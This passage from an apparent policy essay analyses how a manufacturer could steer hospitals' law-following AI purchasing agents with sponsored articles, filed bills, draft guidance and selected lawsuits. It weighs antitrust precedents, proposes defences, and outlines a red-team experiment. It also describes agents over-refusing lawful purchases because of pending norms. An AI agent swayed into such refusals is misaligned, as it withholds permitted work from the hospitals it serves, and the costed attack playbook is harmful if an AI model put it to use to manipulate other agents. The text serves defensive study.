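The $300,000 budget assumed earlier would allow $5,000 per article. But 100 existing articles is a generous estimate for such a narrow subject. If there were only ten, again evenly divided, six new ones would produce the same 69 per cent, and the manufacturer could spend $50,000 on each. That would pay for serious work by well-known scholars, which an agent would have good reason to respect.

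Counting a sponsor once requires knowing which articles it paid for. Suppose only 30 of the 60 disclose the manufacturer's money. The agent counts those 30 as one and the other 30 separately, which gives

(50 + 1 + 30) / (100 + 1 + 30) ≈ 0.62

or 62 per cent, still enough for a refusal. A discount based on provenance, the record of who wrote, paid for and published a document, therefore penalises sponsors who disclose their funding and misses those who hide it.

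The original 100 articles may not be independent either. If a refurbishers' association had paid for 20 of the 50 that answered "no", and the agent counted each sponsor once, it would count 51 articles answering "yes" and 31 answering "no", so the "yes" share would again be 62 per cent. An agent that knew about the manufacturer's funding but not the association's would calculate 50 per cent and treat the bias as corrected.

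This kind of correction is practical only when the agent retrieves the articles and can group them by sponsor. Nobody has tested whether AI agents count legal articles this way. Researchers could do so by giving an agent the same articles with the funding disclosed, hidden or removed, and asking each time what a court would decide.

The weakest part of the agent's method is that it counts articles, which is not how judges decide negligence cases. If the 60 articles all rely on the same 40 reports of wrong doses, they contain one argument, and a single article with failure rates for both new and refurbished pumps could outweigh them all.

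## Where advocacy ends and manipulation begins

The manufacturer's 60 articles, ten bills, draft safety notice and ten lawsuits would all be legal. Many people would admire the same work if a patients' group did it. Anyone who calls the manufacturer's campaign manipulation has to explain how it differs from ordinary politics.

### The objection from ordinary lobbying

There is a serious case that influencing AI agents through proposed or soft law does not differ from ordinary lobbying. Companies lobby over enacted law too, so an agent that follows only statutes already obeys rules that interested parties helped write. People also complied early with expected rules long before AI, as companies do when they follow the FDA's draft guidance. If a hospital's agent gives too much weight to a bill that has no chance of passing, the fault seems to lie with the agent, and its developer should fix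 it.

American law strongly supports this view. In the early 1950s, eastern U.S. railroads campaigned for laws that would hurt the trucking companies competing with them for long-distance freight. The truckers said the campaign had persuaded Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier loads. They sued under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961).

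The justices reasoned that representative government depends on people telling their representatives what they want, and that the Constitution protects the right to petition. Selfish motives made no difference, because people who hope to gain an advantage over competitors probably supply much of the information that governments act on, and silencing them would leave officials less informed.

Kolt and colleagues say that law gets some of its legitimacy from the public's chance to contact legislators and comment on proposed rules. If they are right, lobbying is part of the reason an AI system should defer to law.

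### What enactment adds

Defenders of law-following AI can reply that their argument depends on what happens to a proposal after the lobbying. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the law's moral legitimacy is imperfect, but argue that no other single source of values has more legitimacy in a republic. They quote Justice Neil Gorsuch's explanation that the framers of the US Constitution divided the legislature into bodies with different electorates so that a new law would need the approval of a supermajority of the people's representatives. After a law passes, independent judges decide what it means, and courts can strike it down if it violates the Constitution.

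These steps make lobbying tolerable. The manufacturer's bill has to win votes from legislators who also represent refurbishers, hospitals and patients, and its opponents get time to organise. An agent that refuses refurbished pumps as soon as someone files the bill gives the manufacturer the effect of a law before opponents can organise or any official has decided whether to pass it. The reasoning in *Noerr* relies on the same separation between asking for a law and deciding whether to pass it, because legislators and governors remained responsible for that decision.

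Early compliance by people is different because they make the decision themselves. A hospital director who reads about the bill and switches to new pumps has used her own judgment, and she can change her mind. An agent that refuses her instruction has overridden her judgment. If the agent only tells her about the bill, the lobbying objection succeeds, because she is in the same position as any well-informed buyer.

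The argument from enactment fits statutes much better than other binding law. Agencies issue regulations without a vote in either chamber, and judges developed much of the law of negligence case by case, yet O'Keefe and colleagues treat regulations and decided cases as authoritative. The lack of a vote by two chambers therefore can't by itself disqualify a norm. Statutes, regulations and rulings all come from a public body that has chosen to use its power to bind people. A bill that has passed one chamber is partway to meeting that condition, whereas no public body has begun to make a trade association's standard binding.

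Hernandez Delgado (2025) objects in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that enacted law only partly reflects a broad consensus, since it can lag behind society and embody the biases of dominant groups. This is a good reason not to assume that enacted laws are fair, but it gives AI agents little reason to defer to unenacted norms, because a group powerful enough to bias a statute can usually bias a draft more easily. When a bill really would correct an outdated law, an agent can still consider the reasons for it, and O'Keefe and colleagues do not rule out moral reasoning by AI agents.

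All this counts against agents that obey unenacted norms. It does not show that the people who produce those norms have done anything wrong.

### Concealment, aim and misjudgment

A sponsor might be manipulating an AI system if the sponsor hides its role, doesn't want the law or judgment it appears to seek, or can succeed only when the system misjudges the norm's standing.

Hidden sponsorship is the most obvious warning sign. The railroads' public relations firm wrote material that seemed to come from independent citizens and civic groups. The U.S. Supreme Court said this fell far short of accepted ethical standards, but held it irrelevant to the truckers' antitrust claim. The truckers had likewise gotten people in other industries to contact legislators without revealing who had asked them to. Every public relations firm the railroads interviewed had proposed the technique.

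Under a test based on concealment, a good deal of ordinary lobbying would count as manipulation. So would a nurse's report of faulty pumps if she made it anonymously for fear of losing her job. A manufacturer that openly put its name to ten bills would pass, even though the bills could still mislead AI agents.

Looking at the sponsor's aim avoids some of these mistakes, since a company that files a bill only to influence AI agents does not need it to pass. But motives are usually mixed. A ban would be worth far more to the manufacturer than influencing the agents, so it could honestly say it hoped the bills would pass. The trial court in *Noerr* found that the railroads wanted to hurt the truckers "even though they secured no legislation", but the Supreme Court still ruled for the railroads. It reasoned that any campaign for a law against a competitor may incidentally damage the competitor's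 business, and that the campaigners may well be pleased.

A third approach is to consider how the norm affects the AI system, which doesn't require knowing what the sponsor intended. Suppose an agent knew each bill's true chance of passing, how many lawsuits had settled, and who had paid for every article. If the manufacturer's scheme would then fail, the scheme depends on the agent's misjudgment. But 40 accurate reports of wrong doses would still matter to a fully informed agent.

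It does need some refinement. A sincere legislator may cause a badly designed agent to misjudge without manipulating anyone, so a manipulator must at least expect the misjudgment and rely on it. An agent may also get every fact right. If its rule is to add up the weights of filed bills, the rule may require it to refuse the pumps even when it has correctly identified one company as the source of all ten.

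On the most defensible account, a sponsor manipulates an AI system when it creates or changes a norm expecting the system to give that norm more weight than it deserves. Concealment and indifference to whether the norm is enacted are evidence of manipulation, but not proof. Under a forecast-based rule, the weight a norm deserves is fairly clear, because it depends on the norm's real chance of becoming binding. A status-based rule has no external standard of this kind, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the sponsor of a bill that had passed one chamber had manipulated the system or merely benefited from a rule working as its developer intended.

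### Antitrust law's attempt to draw the line

American courts have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, people who petition the government are generally immune from antitrust liability, even if they hope to destroy a competitor. The exception is a sham, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991) as using the governmental process itself, rather than its outcome, as an anticompetitive weapon. For example, a company might oppose a rival's licence application only to cause expense and delay. In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), the Court considered claims that companies had joined forces to oppose rivals' applications for operating rights through repeated hearings and appeals.

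That description fits the pump scheme well. The manufacturer files bills to influence AI agents through the filing itself, and doesn't need any of the bills to become law. But courts apply a much narrower test.

It comes from *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993). A resort hotel in Palm Springs rented films on videodisc to its guests. Eight film studios, which also licensed films to hotels through a cable system, sued it for copyright infringement and lost. The hotel argued that the suit had been a sham to suppress competition. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a lawsuit is a sham only if it meets two conditions:

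1. It is objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win.
2. It conceals an attempt to harm a competitor through the process of litigation itself.

A court may examine motive only after finding the suit baseless. The studios' claim was reasonable, since courts elsewhere had sided with copyright owners in similar cases. The hotel therefore could not investigate whether the studios had cared about winning, or whether the potential damages justified the cost of suing. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but thought the test too broad. In his view, a suit might be unreasonable even if it had a realistic chance of some insignificant success.

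With even odds, the manufacturer's ten lawsuits would easily pass this test. Hakun (2022), in *Strategic Litigation and Antitrust Petitioning Immunity*, argues that this failing is general, because the test protects plausible suits whose main purpose is to cause harm outside the courtroom and works poorly when motives are mixed. Hakun's leading example is the drug industry, where patent holders can sue to delay cheaper generic versions of their products.

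Hakun argues that neither the Constitution nor precedent requires a suit to be baseless before a court can call it predatory. The proposed replacement includes an analysis of profit sacrifice, which broadly means checking whether the company spent more than it could expect to gain by legitimate means. That might work for expensive lawsuits, but it would struggle with cheap signals. The manufacturer's $300,000 would pay for itself as honest lobbying if it raised the chance of a $60 million ban by only half a percentage point:

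0.005 × $60 million = $300,000

Few judges could say with confidence that ten bills had not done that.

The sham test is even harder to apply to bills than to lawsuits. A court can ask whether a lawsuit has merit under existing law, but a bill is meant to change the law, and a legislature may pass almost anything the constitution allows. Courts also cannot treat a low chance of passing as proof of a sham, since most sincere bills fail too.

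Courts also have reason to be cautious about finding a sham, because a wrong finding punishes someone for exercising a constitutional right and may make others afraid to petition. An AI agent that gives a bill little weight punishes nobody. The manufacturer can still file bills, and it never had a right to have hospitals obey them. Developers can therefore be much more suspicious of strategic norms than courts can be of strategic petitioners.

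### Packing a standards meeting

The immunity is weaker when companies write the norm themselves. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 its members voted on a proposal to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through buildings. Steel conduit producers and their allies had recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and paid more than $100,000 in fees and expenses. Group leaders directed the recruits with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost 394 to 390.

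In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a claim to antitrust immunity by the country's largest steel conduit producer, which a manufacturer of plastic conduit had sued. The steel producer had broken none of the association's rules, and the jury found that it acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe, but neither fact protected it. The jury awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. The award covered only sales lost because of the code's own influence on the market, not losses caused by governments that had made the code law.

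This case is the closest legal precedent for the problem of AI deference to soft law. If the pump manufacturer packed a standards committee and hospitals' agents followed the resulting standard, refurbishers would suffer the same kind of loss, caused by a private text that no government had adopted. But the Court called the case close to the line and limited its ruling to interested parties that take part in deciding a private standard. Companies may still try to persuade the people who decide. The ruling would therefore not cover sponsored articles or a draft notice that the manufacturer sent to a regulator.

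### Three hard cases

A civil rights group that brings a test case usually acts openly and wants to win. But if it takes only its strong cases to judgment, it will mislead an agent that counts judgments, just as the pump suits would. The group is not manipulating the agent, because it wants a binding ruling and would bring the same cases if no AI system existed.

In *Allied Tube*, the U.S. Supreme Court drew a related distinction between the steel producers and civil rights campaigners who had boycotted white merchants. The campaigners wanted equality and, as customers, did not stand to profit from reduced competition. Their motives are a good reason not to penalise such a group, but they should not affect an agent's forecast. The agent should correct for the missing cases no matter who left them out, because a group's victories are not a fair sample even when its motives are good.

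A legislator may also file a bill that she knows will fail, because she wants a hearing or press coverage. A test based on whether she aims to pass the bill would condemn her, which seems wrong, since debate is part of a legislature's job. She wants people to consider an idea, and they still can if an agent puts the bill's chances near zero. She would be manipulating the agents if she learned that hospitals' agents were refusing pumps because of the bill and filed it again to keep them doing so. The two bills could have identical text, so an agent could not tell the sincere one from the manipulative one by reading them.

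Suppose an association of pump makers publishes a signed paper arguing that careful hospitals buy new pumps. The paper hides nothing, and asking whether the association wants it enacted makes no sense. An agent that knows who wrote the paper and assesses its arguments is receiving ordinary advocacy. But signatures don't rule out manipulation. If the association got 60 member companies to publish the same paper under their own names, hoping that agents would count 60 separate opinions, it would be relying on the agents' misjudgment without concealing anything.

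### A cheap voice for weak groups

Deference makes influence cheaper for everyone, which might seem to help groups that can't afford to lobby. A patients' group that can't pay for a campaign to change the law might still find one legislator willing to file a bill. If agents reacted to a single filing, the group's bill would influence them as much as the manufacturer's. This would especially help people whom the legislature tends to ignore, and that neglect is the kind of bias Hernandez Delgado has in mind.

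Nobody has measured who would gain in practice, but there are reasons to doubt that the weak would. Cheap influence also attracts rich buyers. The steel producers and their allies won their vote for roughly $435 per recruit. Where agents respond to the number of articles, money still decides the outcome, since the manufacturer can pay for 60 and a small charity perhaps for one.

An inexpensive way to influence AI agents may be useful only for blocking things. If an agent refuses a purchase whenever any norm opposes it, a bill supporting the purchase has no effect. A patients' group that wanted to block refurbished pumps would gain influence, but a poor rural hospital that needed them would not.

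Weak groups might not keep what they gained. Once strategic filing had led agents to discount all new bills, they would give the patients' sincere bill no more weight than the manufacturer's. The manufacturer could move on to lawsuits or commentary, while the patients might have no money left for either.

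## Rules and checks that make deference harder to exploit

Developers could block most of the manufacturer's schemes by letting a hospital's AI agent refuse a purchase only when enacted law forbids it. They could also let the agent consider unenacted norms but make it harder to produce norms that would influence it. All such rules have drawbacks, usually missed warnings or extra work for people, and the manufacturer can adapt to all of them.

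### Refusing only for enacted law

Under the strictest rule, the agent gives weight only to enacted law and binding court rulings. Ten filed bills, a draft safety notice and 60 sponsored articles would then have no direct effect on which pumps it buys.

The agent still has to know which texts are law. Schwab and colleagues sorted the instruments in their survey into five tiers by formal legal status, ignoring practical effect. An agent could use similar labels, but it would have to change the top tier, which includes bills as well as statutes. Grouping them suits researchers who track legislative activity, but it would make an agent treat every filed bill as primary law. The survey's test for voluntary codes is more useful. A code counts only if following it creates a formal presumption of compliance with a legal duty already in force, so a trade association's pump standard would normally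 fail.

Labels also need dates. De Martim uses the example of a person asking whether Brazil's constitution included a right to housing in 1999. It did not, because an amendment added the right in 2000, but a system that held only the current text would get this wrong. De Martim wants legal databases to record the official acts that began and ended each version of a provision. The databases would also need to cover court rulings. The Brazilian constitution's clause on the presumption of innocence has had the same wording since 1988, but rulings in 2009, 2016 and 2019 each reversed the position on whether a convicted person could be imprisoned before all appeals were over.

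The main drawback of the rule is that the agent may act on law that is about to change. Suppose both chambers of a state legislature have passed a ban on using refurbished pumps, and the governor has promised to sign it on Friday. On Thursday the agent buys 500 refurbished pumps that the hospital expects to use for ten years. The purchase is legal, but the hospital may have to throw the pumps away. A company that profits from an old law would also gain more from each week that the new one is delayed, because agents can do far more business in that week than people could.

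A developer can avoid much of this downside by applying the rule to refusals but not to warnings. The agent would tell the hospital about the ban and let it decide.

Unenacted norms can still influence how the agent reads enacted law, most obviously through words like "reasonable". The documents that accompany a bill can do the same. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that an AI system looking for a law's purpose in such documents must check whether parliament amended the bill before passing it. If so, the parliamentary committee's reasoning replaces the original explanation. An agent that skipped this check might interpret the law using a sponsor's arguments for a version parliament rejected.

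### Waiting for a vote

A less strict rule gives a bill weight only after a step that is hard to fake, such as passage by one chamber. In the invented example of 1,000 possible bans, 20 become law, and all 20 pass a first chamber along the way. Suppose 30 of the other 980 also get that far before failing. A ban that has passed one chamber then has a chance of

20 / (20 + 30) = 0.40

or 40 per cent. If companies start filing bills to influence agents, many more doomed bans will be filed, but few will win a vote. Even if the number that do doubles to 60, the chance falls only to 25 per cent:

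20 / (20 + 60) = 0.25

In the same example, strategic filing cut the chance that a filed bill would become a ban from 11 to 3 per cent. A vote is therefore much better evidence than a filing, but the one-in-four chance of a ban after a vote is still a weak reason to refuse a lawful order.

The manufacturer could get around the rule by attaching its ban to a large spending bill that will pass for other reasons. Legislatures with only one chamber, such as Nebraska's, need a different marker. The rule also delays the agent's warnings, which matters most at the end of a session, when a bill can go from its first vote to the governor in days.

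Other channels, except commentary, have rough equivalents. The agent could ignore draft guidance until the regulator finalises it, and give more weight to appeal rulings than to trial verdicts. These stages show that someone completed a procedure, but final guidance is no more binding than a draft, and the manufacturer would only have to wait for the comment period to end.

### A ceiling on unenacted norms

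An agent that adds up the weights of different norms can limit how much the unenacted ones contribute:

total = weight of enacted law + min(ceiling, sum of unenacted weights)

With a ceiling of 0.3 on their total weight and a refusal threshold of 0.4, unenacted norms could never cause a refusal by themselves. The ten filed bills, whose weights add up to 1, would count as 0.3, so the agent would keep buying refurbished pumps. The same ceiling applies to large numbers of articles or notices.

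The ceiling is weak because enacted law is often vague. If the agent gives a hospital's general duty of care a weight of 0.2 against refurbished pumps, the total rises to 0.5 and the agent refuses. The manufacturer would therefore tie each of its bills and articles to an existing legal duty. The ceiling also does little against selected lawsuits, because they change the agent's view of what enacted law already requires.

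A ceiling also discards information. Once three filed bills reach the ceiling of 0.3, a regulator's carefully researched warning adds nothing. A ban that both chambers have passed counts for no more than those three bills. If the developer had set one ceiling for the whole purchase instead of one for each product, the manufacturer could use it up with weak norms before a regulator published a warning about the manufacturer's pumps.

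### Caution without permission

Developers could also adopt a caution-only rule, which lets unenacted norms make an agent more careful but never less careful. Kolt and colleagues describe compliance with law as a lower bound on how AI systems should behave, which other safeguards can supplement. Under the rule, unenacted norms could raise that bound but not lower it. The rule is therefore a good defence against permissive norms. For example, a bill to repeal a safety test would not let the agent skip the test, and neither would an announcement that inspectors had stopped checking for it.

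A rule that lets pending bills make an agent more cautious but never less does nothing to protect a rival. The hospital needs pumps, so an agent that becomes cautious about refurbished ones buys new ones. The manufacturer's ten restrictive bills work as before and bring in the same $6 million before costs. The refurbishers, however, lose a way to respond. If they find a legislator to file a bill confirming that hospitals may use refurbished pumps, the agent ignores the bill because it would only make the agent less cautious.

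The refurbishers could retaliate with a bill to ban new pumps that lack an extra test. The agent might then refuse both new and refurbished pumps, and the hospital would keep using worn-out ones. A caution-only rule that treats every refusal as the careful choice overlooks the safety risks of not buying.

Lawfare's *Proceedings* mention a related worry that requiring private companies to use law-following AI would favour established firms. A caution-only rule could add to that advantage, since an established firm can usually describe a newcomer's cheaper product as unproven.

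The rule works better if the agent is cautious in ways that do not favor one supplier. It could ask every supplier for failure rates and test results, or negotiate a right to return the pumps if the law changes. These steps take time, but they leave the manufacturer little to gain from a bill that will not pass.

### How courts weigh an agency's opinion

All these rules assign weight by a text's category or legal effect. American courts weigh agencies' opinions more flexibly, under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). Seven workers at a Texas packing plant sued for overtime for the several nights a week they had agreed to spend in or near the company's fire hall in case of an alarm. Alarms were rare, and the hall had beds and a pool table. The federal official who enforced the wage law took the position that the waiting counted as work, except for time spent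 sleeping or eating.

The statute did not specify how much weight judges should give this official's views. The U.S. Supreme Court held that these views did not bind courts, but that judges could use them for guidance because the official had a duty to apply the law and likely had more experience of such cases than a judge. The weight of an agency's opinion would depend on how thoroughly the agency had considered the question, whether its reasoning was valid, whether it had been consistent, and anything else that gave the opinion "power to persuade, if lacking power to control."

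*Skidmore* became less important after 1984, when *Chevron* required courts to accept any permissible agency reading of an ambiguous statute. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now find the best reading themselves, though they may still consult the agency's. The Court considered an agency's reading especially useful if it dates from around the time the statute passed and has stayed the same since, or if it depends on facts within the agency's expertise.

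A hospital's agent could use the *Skidmore* factors to assess the draft notice on infusion pumps. The notice relies on 40 reports of wrong doses but gives no failure rate for new pumps, so it would score poorly on thoroughness. If the regulator had never addressed the question before, the regulator would also have no record of consistency. Under *Skidmore*, an agency's opinion helps a court decide what an existing law means, so the notice could inform the agent's view of "reasonable care" but could not itself serve as a ban.

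Some of the *Skidmore* factors are easy to imitate. *Skidmore in the Post-Loper Bright Era of Environmental Law* (Jacobi and Mickel, 2025) advises lawyers on how to argue each factor. Courts have looked for detailed analysis and cited sources, and one judge relied on ten pages of highly technical reasoning from the Food and Drug Administration. A language model can now write ten such pages in minutes, so length and citations are poor evidence that anyone investigated carefully.

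Formal procedure is harder to imitate. Courts often give more weight to a position that has been through public comment. One appeals court held that a junior employee's view could not be thorough, partly because the employee did not report to the head of the department. That reasoning would rule out relying on an informal letter a company had obtained from a regulator's staff. Consistency over many years is even harder to imitate. In one recent case, the Department of Labor had held the same position for 80 years, a history no company could fabricate. But lawyers can make a new position look old. Jacobi and Mickel describe a bankruptcy court that upheld a new pension regulation partly because it resembled earlier rules for similar situations.

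An agent that checks the manufacturer's reasoning is hard to fool with an invalid argument, but a valid argument from selected facts can still mislead it. When the regulator publishes text that the manufacturer drafted, the agent may also mistake it for the work of the regulator's scientists and credit it with their expertise.

Evidence is mixed on whether this kind of graded weight changes decisions. Jacobi and Mickel reviewed 30 federal cases from the seven months after *Loper Bright* and found that courts gave weight to the agency's interpretation and upheld it in 22. Goodwin and Holm examined 91 cases from the first 14 months in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (2026). In 49 of them, a judge had to find the best reading of an ambiguous term and did not conclude that Congress had left the choice to the agency. Agencies won 8 of the 15 in which the judge applied some part of *Skidmore*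 (53 per cent) and 19 of the other 34 (56 per cent). Fifteen cases are too few to rule out an effect, and judges may turn to *Skidmore* mainly when a case is close.

Judges also disagree about when to use *Skidmore* deference. Goodwin and Holm found that some treat it as optional, others reserve it for technical questions, and a few seem to consider it mandatory. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025) reports that appeals courts have begun to differ on how much weight it allows. McGinnis and Pillari's *Against Deferential Skidmore* (2026) calls its status ambiguous.

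A developer who wanted more consistency could turn the factors into a score, with points for features such as citations and public comment. But the manufacturer could then use the scoring criteria as a checklist. Judges are less predictable, which at least makes it hard to know in advance which document will persuade them.

### Counting each sponsor once

An agent that counts each sponsor once could treat the manufacturer's ten copied bills as one bill and its 60 articles as one article. This rule would help less with guidance, because the manufacturer needs only one notice, and that notice carries the regulator's name.

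For lawsuits, the agent would group cases by funder and include those that settled. Drawing judicial panels at random would stop a funder from choosing its court, and a limit modelled on the *Erie* guess would exclude irrelevant influences on a ruling, but neither would account for the cases that settled.

As with the articles, the rule works only if the agent knows who the sponsor is. De Martim wants legal databases to record a norm's provenance, meaning the chain of official acts behind it. This would show that a bill had not become law, and perhaps who introduced it, but not that a manufacturer had drafted it. Somebody would have to collect that information separately, and sponsors can hide behind trade associations and consultants.

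An agent also cannot rely on a source's apparent standing. Schuster and colleagues found that models preferred information with any named source to information with none. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. A company can put names on its articles and buy followers without making the articles any more independent.

When the agent cannot identify sponsors, it can assume that sources which agree are partly copies of one another. Statisticians use a standard formula for the number of independent observations that *n* correlated ones are worth:

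effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *r* is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 for fully independent to 1 for copies. In the earlier example, 110 articles said that a hospital would be negligent to buy refurbished pumps and 50 said that it would not. A simple count gives 69 per cent for "yes", above the agent's 60 per cent cut-off. If the agent assumes a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, the 110 articles are worth about 9.2 and the 50 are worth about 8.5:

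9.2 / (9.2 + 8.5) ≈ 0.52

The "yes" share falls to 52 per cent, and the agent buys the refurbished pumps without having identified the sponsor. However, the agent would give almost the same answer if 110 lawyers had reached their conclusions independently. A correction this strong gives almost no weight to real agreement among experts, so it suits narrow questions that few people write about without a client.

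### Delay and expiry

A developer can also make weight depend on time. With a delay, the agent ignores a new norm for, say, three months, which gives rivals and reporters time to examine it. With expiry, the norm loses weight if nothing official happens to it. For a filed bill with an initial weight of 0.1, a half-life of six months gives

weight = 0.1 × 0.5^(months since last official step / 6)

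If an agent added up the ten pump bills, the total would start at 1 and drop below the threshold of 0.4 after about eight months. With a three-month delay, the bills could cause refusals only from the third month to the eighth. That is still long enough to affect many purchases, but a bill that could otherwise sit untouched for two years would lose most of its influence. Expiry would work for agents roughly as the "reasonable dispatch" requirement works for towns with pending ordinances.

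The manufacturer would respond by refiling its bills or having the sponsors make trivial amendments. To prevent this, the expiry period should restart only after a step that needs other people's agreement, such as a committee vote. Expiry would also penalise honest proposals that move slowly, such as treaties and major regulations, which can take years and still succeed.

Delay is dangerous when the norm contains urgent facts. If a regulator's notice includes 40 reports of wrong doses, patients could be hurt while the agent waits three months. The agent should therefore consider the reports immediately and delay only giving weight to the notice's official status. Expiry makes little sense for precedents set through lawsuits, which do not become weaker merely because no one has cited them for six months.

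An agent can't apply either rule using only what its model learned in pre-training, so it would have to look up the norm's current status before relying on it.

### Referral to a person and a record of the decision

The agent can ask the hospital how much weight to give an unenacted norm instead of deciding for itself. Lawfare's *Proceedings* quote O'Keefe and colleagues' warning that consulting a human lawyer on every legal question would make an agent far less efficient. But the agent would need to ask only when an unenacted norm would change its decision. It could make the decision twice, once with the norm and once without, and refer the purchase to the hospital if the results differ.

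If this happens in all 4,000 purchases in the invented example and takes a manager half an hour each time, the total is 2,000 hours, or about $200,000 at $100 an hour. That is a modest cost, spread across many hospitals, for defeating a scheme worth $6 million to the manufacturer.

However, removing norms one at a time can miss the cause. If the agent refuses because ten bills add up to 1, removing any one of them leaves 0.9, and it still refuses. No bill would be recorded as having made a difference. The agent should also remove norms in groups, such as all ten pump bills or everything from one sponsor.

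Rerunning the decision is more reliable than asking the agent for its reasons. Schuster and colleagues also asked their models which of two sources was more credible, and compared the answers with how the models had behaved when those sources conflicted. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models' stated preference was significantly in the opposite direction from their behaviour.

An explanation can still help the manager. The Cambridge workshop discussed argument graphs, diagrams that link each step of a legal argument to its support. A graph might show that the agent's claim of negligence depended entirely on a paper from an association of pump makers. The workshop also considered ways to record agents' reasoning, because people need these records to assign liability or contest a decision.

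Records would be most useful if hospitals pooled them. Pooling 300 logs could reveal that the same bill had changed all the hospitals' orders, even if each log might show only a single cautious purchase. Refurbishers would then know why their sales had changed. Hospitals may not want to share purchasing data, though, and a manufacturer with access to it could see which of its signals had worked.

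The wording of a referral matters because people can also be steered. A busy manager who reads that ten states are considering a ban may choose new pumps to avoid trouble. The agent should say that no bill has had a hearing, that one company appears to have written all ten, and that a ban in the hospital's own state is unlikely. If the manufacturer produced enough norms to trigger constant referrals, managers might start approving whatever the agent suggested.

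### An experiment to measure the weakness

To set these rules sensibly, developers need to know how their agents treat unenacted norms now. They could start by changing a document's status line in a simple purchasing task and checking whether the agent's behavior changes. A fuller experiment would also vary how many sources mention the norm and whether they are independent.

Researchers could write 60 tasks in which an agent buys a product for a hospital, and vary whether a ban on the cheapest lawful product is enacted, pending, withdrawn or absent. In the first three cases, the agent would find one report about the ban, ten reports from one sponsor, or ten from unconnected sponsors. With the no-ban case, that makes ten conditions, so running each task ten times in each condition would take 6,000 runs per model. The researchers would record whether the agent bought the product, warned the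 hospital, referred the choice to a person, or refused.

If R is the share of runs in which the agent avoids the product, its deference to a pending ban is

(R pending − R absent) / (R enacted − R absent)

Suppose an agent avoids a product in 2 per cent of runs with no ban, 34 per cent with a pending ban and 82 per cent with an enacted one. The pending ban raises avoidance by 32 percentage points and the enacted ban by 80, so the pending ban has 40 per cent of the effect of the enacted one, a score of 0.4. A withdrawn ban should score zero, because it can no longer become law. Ten reports from one sponsor should have no more effect than one report with the same content. Any excess would measure how much the sponsor could gain through repetition.

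The enacted condition is essential because agents often ignore real law. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models 600 ordinary requests in areas such as data protection and consumer protection. An agent could fulfil each request lawfully or unlawfully, and the benchmark checked its actions against a list based on EU legislation. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in about 55 per cent of runs and the worst in 38 per cent. Giving Gemini the relevant legal text and telling it to comply made a negligible difference. These models are now old, but the result shows why an agent that buys a product despite a pending ban may be ignoring law altogether, rather than recognising that the ban is not yet in force.

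*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) likewise reports that agents tend to put completing the task ahead of obeying US copyright law. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces a benchmark that turns regulations into tasks where success and compliance conflict. The benchmark examines each step the agent takes as well as the result. The pump experiment would also need a record of each step, because if an agent silently left refurbished pumps off its shortlist, the result would show only that it bought new ones.

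Benchmarks designed to catch lawbreaking can miss excessive deference. Lichkovski and colleagues discarded any run in which the model did not use the necessary tool, so an agent would have lost no points for refusing a lawful request. A developer who trained agents to do well on such a test could make them more deferential to bills and guidance without noticing. The pump experiment should count unnecessary refusals as errors.

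Schuster and colleagues' methods would also help. The team invented facts and sources so that models could not rely on their training, and presented each pair of statements in both orders. Even when models could reply that a question was unanswerable, most still chose an answer in the majority of cases, despite having too little information. An agent might likewise fail to refer a purchase to a person when it should, so researchers should record referrals separately from refusals.

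The experiment could then become a red-team exercise, in which testers try to make the system fail. A second AI system would play the manufacturer, with a budget of $300,000 and a price for each bill, article and lawsuit. It would look for the cheapest combination that changed the agent's purchases. The developer could then compare the cost per changed decision with the $1,500 the manufacturer earns from each sale. The scheme would be unprofitable if the cost were above $1,500, but the defences would have failed if it were $75, as in the original scheme.

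Lawfare's *Proceedings* already list robustness against adversarial attacks among the criteria for evaluating legal AI. The *Proceedings* also warn that test questions can leak into training data and that people can game benchmarks. Testers would have to keep some tasks private and be careful about publishing the cheapest attack, since real manufacturers could learn from it what to buy.

### Defences against the four channels

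| Defence | Bills | Guidance | Lawsuits | Commentary | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted law only | Strong | Strong, unless the law is vague | Partial, since binding rulings count | Strong, unless the law is vague | Change how the agent reads a vague duty |
| Hard-to-fake stage | Strong against filed bills | Stops drafts only | Partial, by favouring appeal rulings | None | Attach the ban to a bill that will pass anyway |
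| Ceiling on total weight | Limits volume | Limits volume | Weak | Limits volume | Combine weak norms with a vague legal duty |
| Caution only | Stops permissive bills | Stops relaxed enforcement from excusing violations | Stops predicted rulings from excusing violations | Stops articles from excusing violations | Present an attack on a rival as a safety concern |
| One sponsor counts once | Strong against copied bills | Weak | Partial, if the funder is known | Strong, if funding is known | Hide the sponsor |
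| Delay and expiry | Removes stalled bills | Removes old drafts | Weak | Weak | Refile or revise the text |
| Referral and records | Useful | Useful | Useful, if the agent reports settlements | Useful, if funding is known | Overload or frighten the person deciding |

Companies can also exploit these defences by falsely accusing a sound norm's supporters of manipulation. An agent should therefore require evidence of manipulation before it discounts a norm, and should still consider the facts and arguments behind it.
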